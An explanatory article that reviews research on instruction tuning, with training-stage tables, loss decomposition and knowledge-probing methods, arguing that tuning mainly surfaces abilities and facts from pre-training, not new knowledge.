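# Why instruction tuning improves performance on new tasks more than it adds new facts

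## What instruction tuning trains and how new facts are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast body of web pages, papers and code, a stage called pre-training. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

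Instruction tuning is a further round of training that makes the model answer reliably. Developers collect instructions, pair each one with a good response, and train the model to reproduce the responses. The tuned model usually becomes much better at kinds of task that are not in the pairs, but it seems to learn rather few of the facts they contain. Both findings depend on what the training rewards and what the tests can detect.

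### The stages of training

Most leading developers do not publish their training recipes, but a few, including the Allen Institute for AI, release everything. The institute's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each training stage for a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network). Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) does the same for a model about a tenth of that size.

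| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, 32B | SmolLM3, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens | 11.2 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | two runs of 100 billion tokens, weights averaged | about 140 billion tokens (35 billion, four passes) |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.2 billion tokens | about 8 billion tokens (1.8 billion, four passes) |
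| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of responses | pairs of responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 750 steps | none |

Mid-training uses the same kind of prediction as pre-training, but on a smaller, richer mix of data with a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Long-context extension trains the model to handle longer inputs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on input-output pairs, and is called instruction tuning when the inputs are instructions. Preference tuning uses a better and a worse response to the same prompt and shifts the model's probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a checker or another model scores them.

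SFT uses far fewer tokens than pre-training, under 1% as many for Olmo 3 Think and under 0.1% for SmolLM3. Olmo 3 Think's share is that high because the model learns to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. SFT for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, used 3.4 billion tokens. The order of the training stages has stayed the same since. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes 7.1 trillion tokens of pre-training and about 100 billion of mid-training, then long-context extension, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

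Recent base models have already been trained on instruction data, even though a base model is supposed to be one that has not yet been tuned to follow instructions. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training to prepare for the later stages, and Hugging Face added instruction and reasoning datasets in the last phase of pre-training. Comparing a 2025 base model with its tuned version therefore probably understates how much instruction data contribute overall.

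### The loss, and one training pair

Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss smaller. In pre-training the loss counts every token of the document. In SFT it normally counts only the response. Write x for the instruction and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response. The loss for one pair is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

that is, the negative sum, over the response, of the log probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the instruction and the response so far. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. Improbable tokens cost a lot.

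*TrajLong* (2026) uses both conventions. It computes the loss at all valid positions during mid-training, but only on the assistant's reasoning, responses and tool calls during SFT. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) also masks the instruction tokens, so that the model learns to respond to prompts without overfitting to their wording. With this masking, a fact that appears only in the instruction is still part of the model's input, but the loss never directly rewards the model for producing it.

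Now take a single pair. The instruction is "Where is Benedict located?" and the response is "Hubbard County". The example comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, who found that Google's PaLM 2-S base model never got it right. To see what the loss rewards here, split the probability of the response in two:

p(Hubbard County | question) = p(a short place name | question) × p(Hubbard County | question, a short place name)

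The first factor covers the manner of answering, which here means giving only a place name, with no preamble or second question. The second covers the fact. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the product becomes a sum of one term for manner and one for fact.

Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives a 5% chance to answering with a short place name and, among those answers, a 1 in 10,000 chance to Hubbard County. The manner term is then about 3.0 and the fact term about 9.2, for a loss of 12.2. If we tune the model on thousands of other "Where is … located?" pairs, leaving out Benedict, the manner term can fall almost to zero because every pair teaches the same manner. The loss on Benedict then drops to roughly 9.2, even though tuning has added no information about where Benedict is.

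Training on the Benedict pair changes both terms at once, and the loss doesn't measure them separately. But thousands of other pairs also help the model learn the manner of answering, while perhaps none of them helps it learn the fact. PaLM 2-S's wrong answers fit this split fairly well. After a few solved examples in the prompt, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, all short place names.

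### Other ways to change or inform a model

Several methods vary this recipe. LoRA keeps the same loss but freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. These matrices amount to less than 1% of the model's parameters, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). (The superficial alignment hypothesis is that tuning mostly selects how a model responds.) Continued pre-training uses the pre-training loss, which counts every token, on plain documents, usually from one subject area. Developers often use it to update a model's knowledge.

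Self-distillation trains a model while keeping its output probabilities close to those of a copy of itself, which limits how much the new material changes its other behavior. Retrieval requires no training. A search system finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, and the model reads the fact there instead of recalling it.

### What counts as a new task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function that grades each input-output pair. For school arithmetic, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the scoring function returns 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. A model's score on the task is its average grade over inputs drawn from the distribution.

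Task generalisation is better performance on kinds of task that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Researchers test for it by holding out whole kinds of task, tuning the model on the rest, and comparing its scores on the held-out kinds before and after tuning. If the tuning data contain translation and summarising but no arithmetic, a rise in the arithmetic score is task generalisation, while a rise on new translation problems is ordinary learning.

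"Held out" also has weaker meanings that are easy to confuse. Ettinger and colleagues removed post-training examples that overlap heavily with test questions, which guards against memorised answers but leaves many similar problems in the data. They also waited until release to run four benchmarks on their base models, covering knowledge questions, code, mathematics and a broad mix of reasoning, so that they could not tune their development choices to those tests. Even with both steps, arithmetic is still a familiar kind of task for a model that has trained on it.

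Deciding what counts as a new kind also takes judgement. Gekhman and colleagues set aside 12 types of factual question as unfamiliar ones, then dropped five because they were too close to the training types. For example, "Where did this person die?" may draw on the same knowledge as "Where was this person born?"

Under this definition, a quiz about where places are counts as a task, and its score depends on stored facts. A tuned model that does better on a new kind of quiz has generalised to a new task, but a reader could equally take the result as evidence that the model gained facts.

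### What counts as a fact, and as an unknown one

Researchers in this area usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Benedict, located in, Hubbard County). The public database Wikidata stores millions of these triples, and researchers turn them into questions using a template for each relation. This format leaves out much of what people call knowledge, such as explanations and procedures, but it makes scoring simple. The questions are normally closed-book, meaning the model must answer from its weights without a source text.

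To show that training added a fact, researchers must first show that the model lacked it. Asking once is a poor test because a base model's answer varies with the wording of the prompt and with chance. Gekhman and colleagues developed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to identify missing facts for an experiment on how quickly a model learns them.

For each question, they write ten prompts. Each prompt starts with four randomly chosen solved questions about the same relation and ends with the question being tested. The solved examples show the base model the expected format, so a wrong answer is less likely to be a formatting failure. For each prompt, they collect one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks partly at random. This gives 170 answers per question and over 15 million for the whole dataset.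 The fractions of greedy and sampled answers that are correct determine the question's category.

| Category | Rule | Example question and correct answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | greedy answers always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | greedy answers sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
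| WeaklyKnown | greedy answers never correct, sampled answers sometimes | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | no answer ever correct | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

These shares are specific to PaLM 2-S and this dataset, and testing another model would sort the same questions differently. The shares also vary a lot by relation. About 40% of the "Where is … located?" questions were classified as Unknown, compared with under 5% of the "Which country is … located in?" questions.

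This method has two weaknesses. First, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so "Minnesota" would count as wrong for Benedict's location because the reference is "Hubbard County", even though that county is in Minnesota. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand and found that 90 were wrong; the others were paraphrases, or right at a coarser or finer level of detail. Second, 170 tries can miss an answer that the model rarely gives. If the correct answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance on each of the 160 sampled tries, all 160 would miss it about 85% of the time. "Unknown" therefore means that no try matched the reference answer, and the weights may still contain a faint trace of the fact.

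The Unknown label is reasonably accurate. After tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The figure was higher with fewer than ten prompts per question, which suggests that repeated prompting detects known facts that fewer prompts would miss.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which no model could have learned in advance, but decided against it. Pairing a real subject with a false object ("Barack Obama was born in London") requires the model to overwrite something it has probably learned, which may be a different problem from adding a fact it lacks. Inventing the subject as well avoids this, but most new facts in real data concern subjects the model has already encountered.

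### Why a higher score need not mean a new fact

When a tuned model scores better on a factual test than its base model did, it often has no more facts than before.

A model may answer more questions correctly after tuning because it better recalls facts it learned in pre-training. Gekhman and colleagues tuned copies of one base model on different question sets of equal size, then tested them on facts that appeared in none of the sets. On the MaybeKnown test questions, the copy tuned on HighlyKnown facts answered 60.1% correctly, and the copy tuned on MaybeKnown facts answered 69.9%. The 9.8-point difference comes entirely from how well each copy recalled facts from pre-training.

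Something similar may explain why the Olmo 3 32B Think model's scores rise and then fall on PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The model scores 33.1 after SFT, 37.0 after preference tuning and 31.9 after the first reinforcement learning run. These changes are far larger than the benchmark's usual variation between runs. Training seems more likely to have changed how readily the model gives a short, committed answer than to have added that many facts with 200,000 preference pairs and then removed them with reinforcement learning. The scores alone cannot confirm this.

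Format can move a score even further. Ettinger and colleagues made multiple-choice versions of several question sets that call for written answers. On Natural Questions, which asks general factual questions, the Olmo 3 32B base model beats Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B by 49.0 to 39.3 when both write out the answer, but Qwen leads 79.9 to 78.0 on the multiple-choice version. The difference between formats is larger for Google's Gemma 3 27B on CoQA, where the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. Gemma scores 12.4 with written answers and 95.8 with multiple choice. A model that picks the right answer that often has plainly understood the passage, so most of the gap must come from how it writes its answers, which instruction tuning trains, or from how the test grades them.

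Finally, a model can answer correctly by guessing. Guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions, where the model can rule out implausible options, but it can also work for written answers. A model that has learned to answer "actor" whenever a question asks about someone's occupation will sometimes be right about people it has no information on.

A convincing test of knowledge injection, meaning training intended to add facts, has to rule out all of these routes. In such a test, researchers first question the model repeatedly to find facts that are Unknown to it. They then tune one copy on responses that state those facts, and a second copy on the same number of responses in the same format about other facts. Finally, they question both copies in wordings that neither has trained on. The second copy gets the same help with format, recall and guessing as the first, so the difference between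 their scores is the best available estimate of how many facts the training added.

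## Large gains on unseen tasks, small gains in facts

Researchers mostly measured task gains and factual gains in separate papers, on different models. The evidence for task gains is stronger because the early experiments tested models on whole types of task that were left out of training. The evidence on facts is more scattered, and one of the clearest statements of it comes from a paper whose own experiments used a training method other than instruction tuning.

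### Holding out whole kinds of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They grouped 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten instruction templates by hand. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative also produced requests to write a review. They called the tuned model FLAN.

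"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested FLAN on each cluster of tasks by tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the other clusters, so "FLAN" refers to several models, each tuned on a different set of clusters. The paper also left out clusters closely related to the one being tested. For example, the copy tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was not tuned on paraphrase datasets either. Some earlier work had counted a dataset as unseen even when the training data included others of the same kind.

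Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, compared with 2.49 trillion in the pre-training data. Afterwards, FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had solved examples in the prompt. But GPT-3 had different pre-training, so the comparison with LaMDA-PT is more informative. The table gives some results from that comparison. Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

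| Held-out dataset | Base model, no examples | Base model, 5 or 10 solved examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA (closed-book questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

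On the first three datasets, a few examples in the prompt improved the base model's scores as much as tuning did. The base model, LaMDA-PT, could already translate French reasonably well, but it rarely did so without an example. On StoryCloze and ANLI, FLAN scored well above the base model even when the base model had examples. But on SNLI, an inference dataset like ANLI, the base model scored 54.7 with examples, while FLAN scored 43.0 without them.

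Better prompting could therefore have produced much of FLAN's improvement, but apparently not all of it. Wei and colleagues tested this further by giving both models a trained prompt. They put ten adjustable vectors in front of the input and trained only those vectors. With 32 training examples, FLAN scored 83.0 on the inference dataset RTE and LaMDA-PT scored 52.4. With a full training set, many of the gaps shrank, but some stayed large. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, FLAN scored 74.0 and LaMDA-PT scored 54.9. A full training set provides many examples from which the vectors can be trained to encode the answer format, so format seems unlikely to explain the whole 19-point gap.

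### What the task gains depend on

Wei and colleagues then found that varying the tasks helped much more than varying the wording of the instructions. They held out inference, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning, and tuned on one to seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. Writing more templates for each dataset made hardly any difference.

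When instructions were removed from the tuning data, leaving only inputs and outputs, the average score over four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Replacing each instruction with a label giving the task and dataset name recovered about half of the loss. The benefit therefore comes partly from learning how an instruction relates to the response, not just from practising many tasks.

Tuning didn't help on some tasks. Seven of the commonsense and pronoun-resolution datasets ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of them. On HellaSwag, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues argue that instructions are largely redundant here because pre-training already taught the model to continue text. This fits the translation result, where the base model's tendency to continue the text was a serious handicap and tuning produced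 a very large gain.

In this experiment, tuning improved held-out scores for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

That limit did not hold in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou, Longpre and colleagues, 2022), which extended the method to 1,836 tasks and to Google's PaLM models. The tuned models were called Flan-PaLM, and the 8-billion-parameter version also improved on held-out tasks. Most of the improvement came by 282 tasks, and adding more helped less.

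Their training mix included nine chain-of-thought datasets, whose responses show the reasoning steps before the answer. When they left these out, tuning made the model worse at held-out problems that require step-by-step reasoning. Including them improved its performance on those problems without hurting it on the others. Tuning on short, direct answers seems to teach a model to answer directly, even when it would do better by working through the problem.

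### Why FLAN's closed-book scores rose

FLAN's TriviaQA score rose from 18.4 to 55.0 on 11,313 questions, a gain of about 4,100 correct answers. This appears to contradict the claim that instruction tuning adds few facts. If these were all new facts, the model must have learned them from the tuning data.

Tuning is very unlikely to have taught FLAN thousands of new answers. The copy of FLAN that took this test had no closed-book question datasets in its tuning data. Reading-comprehension passages may have contained some of the answers, but surely not thousands of the right ones. The base model, LaMDA-PT, also scored 55.1 after seeing ten solved questions, which can't contain the answers to thousands of others. LaMDA-PT must have had most of those answers already and failed to give them when the prompt contained only a question.

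The experiment without instructions supports the same conclusion. Across the closed-book datasets, FLAN averaged 56.6, and the version tuned on bare inputs and outputs averaged 25.5. Both versions were trained on the same underlying examples, so any facts in them were available to both. The 31-point difference has to come from how well each version identified the task in the test question.

Results on Natural Questions are similar, but the highest score is lower. The base model scored 3.2 without examples, and FLAN scored 18.6. Adding solved examples to FLAN's prompt raised its score to 27.2, so without them even the tuned model was failing to give some answers it had already learned.

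The closed-book cluster also includes ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The score on its harder half rose from 42.0 for the base model to 61.7 for FLAN. FLAN's prompts listed the possible answers, while Wei and colleagues tested the base model in GPT-3's format, which compares the probabilities of the candidate answers. Listing the answers in the prompt can help a model choose among them without any new knowledge of science.

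These scores are compatible with FLAN having gained no facts, but they don't prove it, because two models can each answer 55% of the questions correctly without getting the same ones right. Settling this would have required identifying the Unknown questions beforehand, through the kind of repeated questioning Gekhman and colleagues later used.

### Training on the facts themselves

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* that instruction tuning is very effective at improving a model's reasoning and its zero-shot performance (its performance without solved examples), but "does not necessarily teach the model new knowledge". They cited five earlier papers in support, including the Flan-PaLM paper, but did no instruction tuning themselves. Their experiments tested continued pre-training.

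The experiments are still relevant because they show how little a model may learn even from documents that state the facts. Ovadia and colleagues collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from the passages, checked them by hand and kept 910. They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models on the passages, going through them up to five times. In a second version, they added ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage to the training data. For comparison, they tested the original models with retrieval. They counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

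| Model | Before training | Trained on the original passages | Trained with ten paraphrases | Retrieval, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.588 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.353 | 0.219 | 0.392 | 0.585 |
| Orca 2 7B | 0.456 | 0.511 | 0.566 | 0.876 |

Training on the original passages gave Mistral about 21 more correct answers out of 910, a gain small enough to be chance. Llama 2 got worse, and its accuracy fell below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, so the models were learning something, but apparently it was the wording of the passages, and memorising that doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about them.

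Paraphrases helped much more. Mistral gained about 97 correct answers over its untrained score, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models. Ovadia and colleagues proposed that a model needs to see a new fact in many different forms before it can use it. Later methods of training on plain documents build on that idea. Still, paraphrasing closed only about a quarter of the gap between untrained Mistral and Mistral with retrieval, though the test favours retrieval because the questions came from the passages the search system could return.

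The first column gives a reason for caution about factual scores in general. Before any further training, all three models scored above 0.25 on questions about events that happened after their training data ended. Ovadia and colleagues attribute this partly to reasoning and to earlier knowledge that made some options more plausible.

The table also lets us compare a model with and without instruction tuning, because Orca 2 is a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft tuned on instructions. Before any training on the events, Orca 2 scored 0.456 and Llama 2 scored 0.353. Neither had seen the events, so the ten-point gap most likely reflects better guessing and better use of the question. With retrieved passages in the prompt, Orca 2 scored 0.876 and Llama 2 scored 0.585, so the tuned model was much better at using a fact it was given. This is one pair of models on one test, but it shows that instruction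 tuning can help a model answer factual questions much better, and that such a gain is weak evidence that the model has stored more facts.

### Comparing tuned models with their bases

If instruction tuning could easily add facts, training on a more knowledgeable model's responses should be a good way to do it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this approach, a popular shortcut at the time, with ChatGPT's responses. They tuned base models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on a broad dataset of about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, about 27,000 answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. They computed the loss only on the responses.

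In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, human raters judged about 70% of the best model's responses to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily tuned version did so 81% of the time. A second response from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time.

The factual scores followed a different pattern. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31. The last column is for a separate set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the benchmark.

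| Base model | Before tuning | After the broad dataset | After 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Neither change measures how many facts the models gained or lost. Gudibande and colleagues attributed declines like the one in the middle column to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. A model that has learned to write flowing paragraphs will do badly when the scoring requires an exact match to a short answer. The rise in the last column could come from practice at giving short answers, or from better recall of facts the models already had. But the middle column does show that training on thousands of informative responses from a more knowledgeable model produced no visible improvement in factual accuracy.

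The study also found a limit to the gains on tasks. The broadly tuned models followed instructions much better, but they didn't improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, or on HumanEval, a programming test. The MMLU prompt included five solved examples, so the base model already had help with the format.

*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) measures factual knowledge with a test that depends less on instruction-following. The prompt lists 50 pairs, such as scientists and their dates of birth, and ends with a new name instead of a question. The model has to infer the relation from the list, and its answer is the one of 100 candidates to which it gives the highest probability. The test used 20,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 50 relations, and the models included 13 pairs of a base model and its tuned version.

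The tuned version scored lower in 12 of the 13 pairs. The drop ranged from under one point for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 24 points for Google's Gemma 7B. The exception was a version of Mixtral with only supervised fine-tuning, which scored 0.835 against 0.832 for its base model. A Mixtral version that also had preference tuning scored 0.817. Several of the other tuned models had also had reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning may not explain the whole decline. Chat models may also perform worse when given a bare list of names and dates, so they could still have some of the facts they seem to have lost.

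Wu and colleagues also measured the share of one model's correct answers that a second model gets right too, which they call the subsumption rate. It was between 0.78 and 0.93 for the Llama and Mistral families, but only 0.56 and 0.58 for the two Gemma pairs. They concluded that most of the facts in the tuned models were already in the base models.

The conclusion looks right, but it depends on the share of the tuned model's correct answers that its base model also gets right. The reported rates seem to measure the reverse, the share of the base model's correct answers that the tuned model also gets right. Gemma 7B's rate is 0.557, while its base model answers 74.9% of all the questions correctly and should get about 74.9% of any unrelated set right. If 0.557 were the share the conclusion depends on, the base model would do far worse than that on the questions its tuned version gets right,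 which makes no sense for two versions of the same model.

The numbers make sense if they are the share of the base model's correct answers that the tuned model also gets right. In that case, the two versions of Gemma share correct answers on about 41.7% of the questions (0.557 × 74.9%). The tuned version gets 51.1% right, so the base model already answered about 82% of those questions correctly. The same calculation gives between 79% and 98% for the 13 pairs. These figures are approximate because the published rates are averages over the 50 relations.

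The remaining 2% to 21% isn't necessarily new knowledge. The test takes the most probable of 100 candidates as the model's answer, and when two are nearly tied, almost any change to the weights can swap their order. Running the base model twice with different example pairs would show how many answers change because of near-ties alone.

### A recent model before and after tuning

The models in these comparisons are old, and developers now put much more reasoning into their fine-tuning data. The table shows the effect on task scores by comparing the Olmo 3 32B base model with the Think version right after supervised fine-tuning.

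| Test | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.8 | 95.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 77.6 | 88.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 76.2 | 85.3 |

Ettinger and colleagues used different test settings for the base and tuned models, and the tuned model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The differences in scores therefore don't isolate what the fine-tuning data taught. Mathematics is also not an unseen kind of task for this model. The MMLU gain is the hardest to interpret because the test is multiple-choice.

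There is no matching figure for factual recall because the base-model tests don't include PopQA, which measures it. Between the end of SFT and the final Olmo 3.1 Think model, scores rose from 66.2 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 37.0 to 68.1 on IFBench, which tests precise instruction-following. The PopQA score fell from 33.1 to 30.9. These later stages used preference tuning and reinforcement learning rather than SFT, so the results show only that large task gains can continue without any gain in recall.

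Math and factual recall scores were only loosely related among other models in the same evaluation. The older OLMo 2 32B Instruct scored just 0.9 on AIME 2025 but 37.2 on PopQA, the highest PopQA score of the ten models in the main comparison.

Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and DeepSeek's distilled R1 32B are the most useful pair to compare there, because both started from the same Qwen base model. Alibaba tuned the first as a general assistant, while DeepSeek made the second by fine-tuning the base on responses from R1, its own far larger reasoning model. This kind of imitation had failed to improve problem-solving in 2023, but DeepSeek used long worked solutions as the training material. On AIME 2025, a mathematics test, the distilled model scored 56.3 and the general assistant 13.4. On PopQA, which tests factual recall, the distilled model scored 26.7 and the assistant 28.0. The large gain in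 mathematics came with no visible gain in recall, although the distilled model may have learned some facts from R1 that the PopQA score missed, since a change in answering style can hide them.

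## The view that instruction tuning surfaces what pre-training stored

The simplest explanation for this pattern is that instruction tuning adds very little knowledge or ability. The base model has already learned facts, languages and ways of solving problems from trillions of tokens, but it tends to continue a request instead of answering it. Tuning changes which continuations it produces. On this view, one round of tuning can improve performance on many tasks because the model gained the necessary abilities in pre-training, and it adds few facts because it mostly changes how the model uses what it has already learned.

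### A thousand examples

The best-known statement of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that, if this is true, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model.

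"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, or about 750,000 tokens. Of these pairs, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. The prompts varied widely, but the responses mostly kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

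Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on growing samples of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade its responses. The grades stayed flat across a 16-fold increase in data, but more varied prompts and better responses in the training data raised them.

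LIMA's 1,000 training pairs each had only one turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach a model conversation from scratch, so they more likely made an existing ability easier to elicit.

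However, none of these tests measured knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues had found that a model's style can impress raters even when its factual scores don't change. One of LIMA's published conversations also shows that a model doesn't always reproduce a fact it has stored. The model first mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, but a few turns later it writes an essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps out before Armstrong.

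### Which tokens change, and how far a prompt can go

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a tuned model with its base model token by token to see what tuning changed. They had Llama 2 7B Chat respond to 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and response so far, and checked where it ranked the token the chat model chose.

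The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside its top three were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of a response. In one example, the models agreed on the key answer, "Chihuahua", which the base model could produce by itself once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

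Later measurements on reasoning models look similar. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the method to mathematics and reasoning problems. Under one of its two training methods, 78.9% of positions kept the same top token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined reinforcement learning and found almost no change in the probabilities at more than 83% of positions in one setup and 98% in another.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The base model gets the tuned model's text up to each point, so it never has to make the earlier choices itself. And a fact may take up only two or three tokens of a long response, so a model could state a newly learned fact in every response and barely change the average. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this to chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the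 time, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tried to get the same behavior without any training. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains a general description of a good assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5.

| Model | Overall | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, simple template | 2.90 | 3.14 |
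| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.16 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.47 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B base, URIAL | 4.63 | 4.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.44 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.67 | 4.54 |

The prompt raised Llama 2 7B's factuality grade by a full point, although the prompt's three examples (on renewable energy, questioning a suspect, and a friend who stole money) can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Some of the rise may come from graders favoring well-organized text, but the rest must come from facts the base model already had.

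The URIAL prompt did less well on a wider set of models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and its responses are graded out of 10. Llama 2 70B with URIAL nearly matched its tuned version, scoring 7.11 against 7.20. But the prompted Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 against 8.74 for its tuned version, and the base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 against 8.99. The follow-up questions caused much of the shortfall, probably because URIAL's examples have only one turn. Adding more examples helped, but the scores levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

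Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues generated the text. They always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first question with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did about equally well under every setting. So one effect of tuning is to make good responses so probable that the method of picking tokens hardly matters.

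Lin and colleagues themselves expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning. There is a separate dispute over whether the remaining gap reflects new abilities or only old ones that a short prompt can't bring out, with evidence from scaling and reasoning tasks.

### Training on responses without instructions

If a base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, it shouldn't need training examples that pair the two. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with a method they call response tuning. They replaced each instruction in LIMA's data (1,030 examples, including the dialogues) with an empty string and trained models on the responses alone.

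Another language model then compared each response with one from a normally tuned copy of the same base model, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of the time, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The OLMo result is more useful because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pre-training.

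Hewitt and colleagues also tested directly whether models connect instructions with their responses. They gave each model an instruction and compared the probabilities it assigned to the real response and to a good response to a different instruction. The Llama 2 base model gave the real response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. So the base model could already match responses to instructions, but it gave all such responses a very low probability compared with other continuations of the text.

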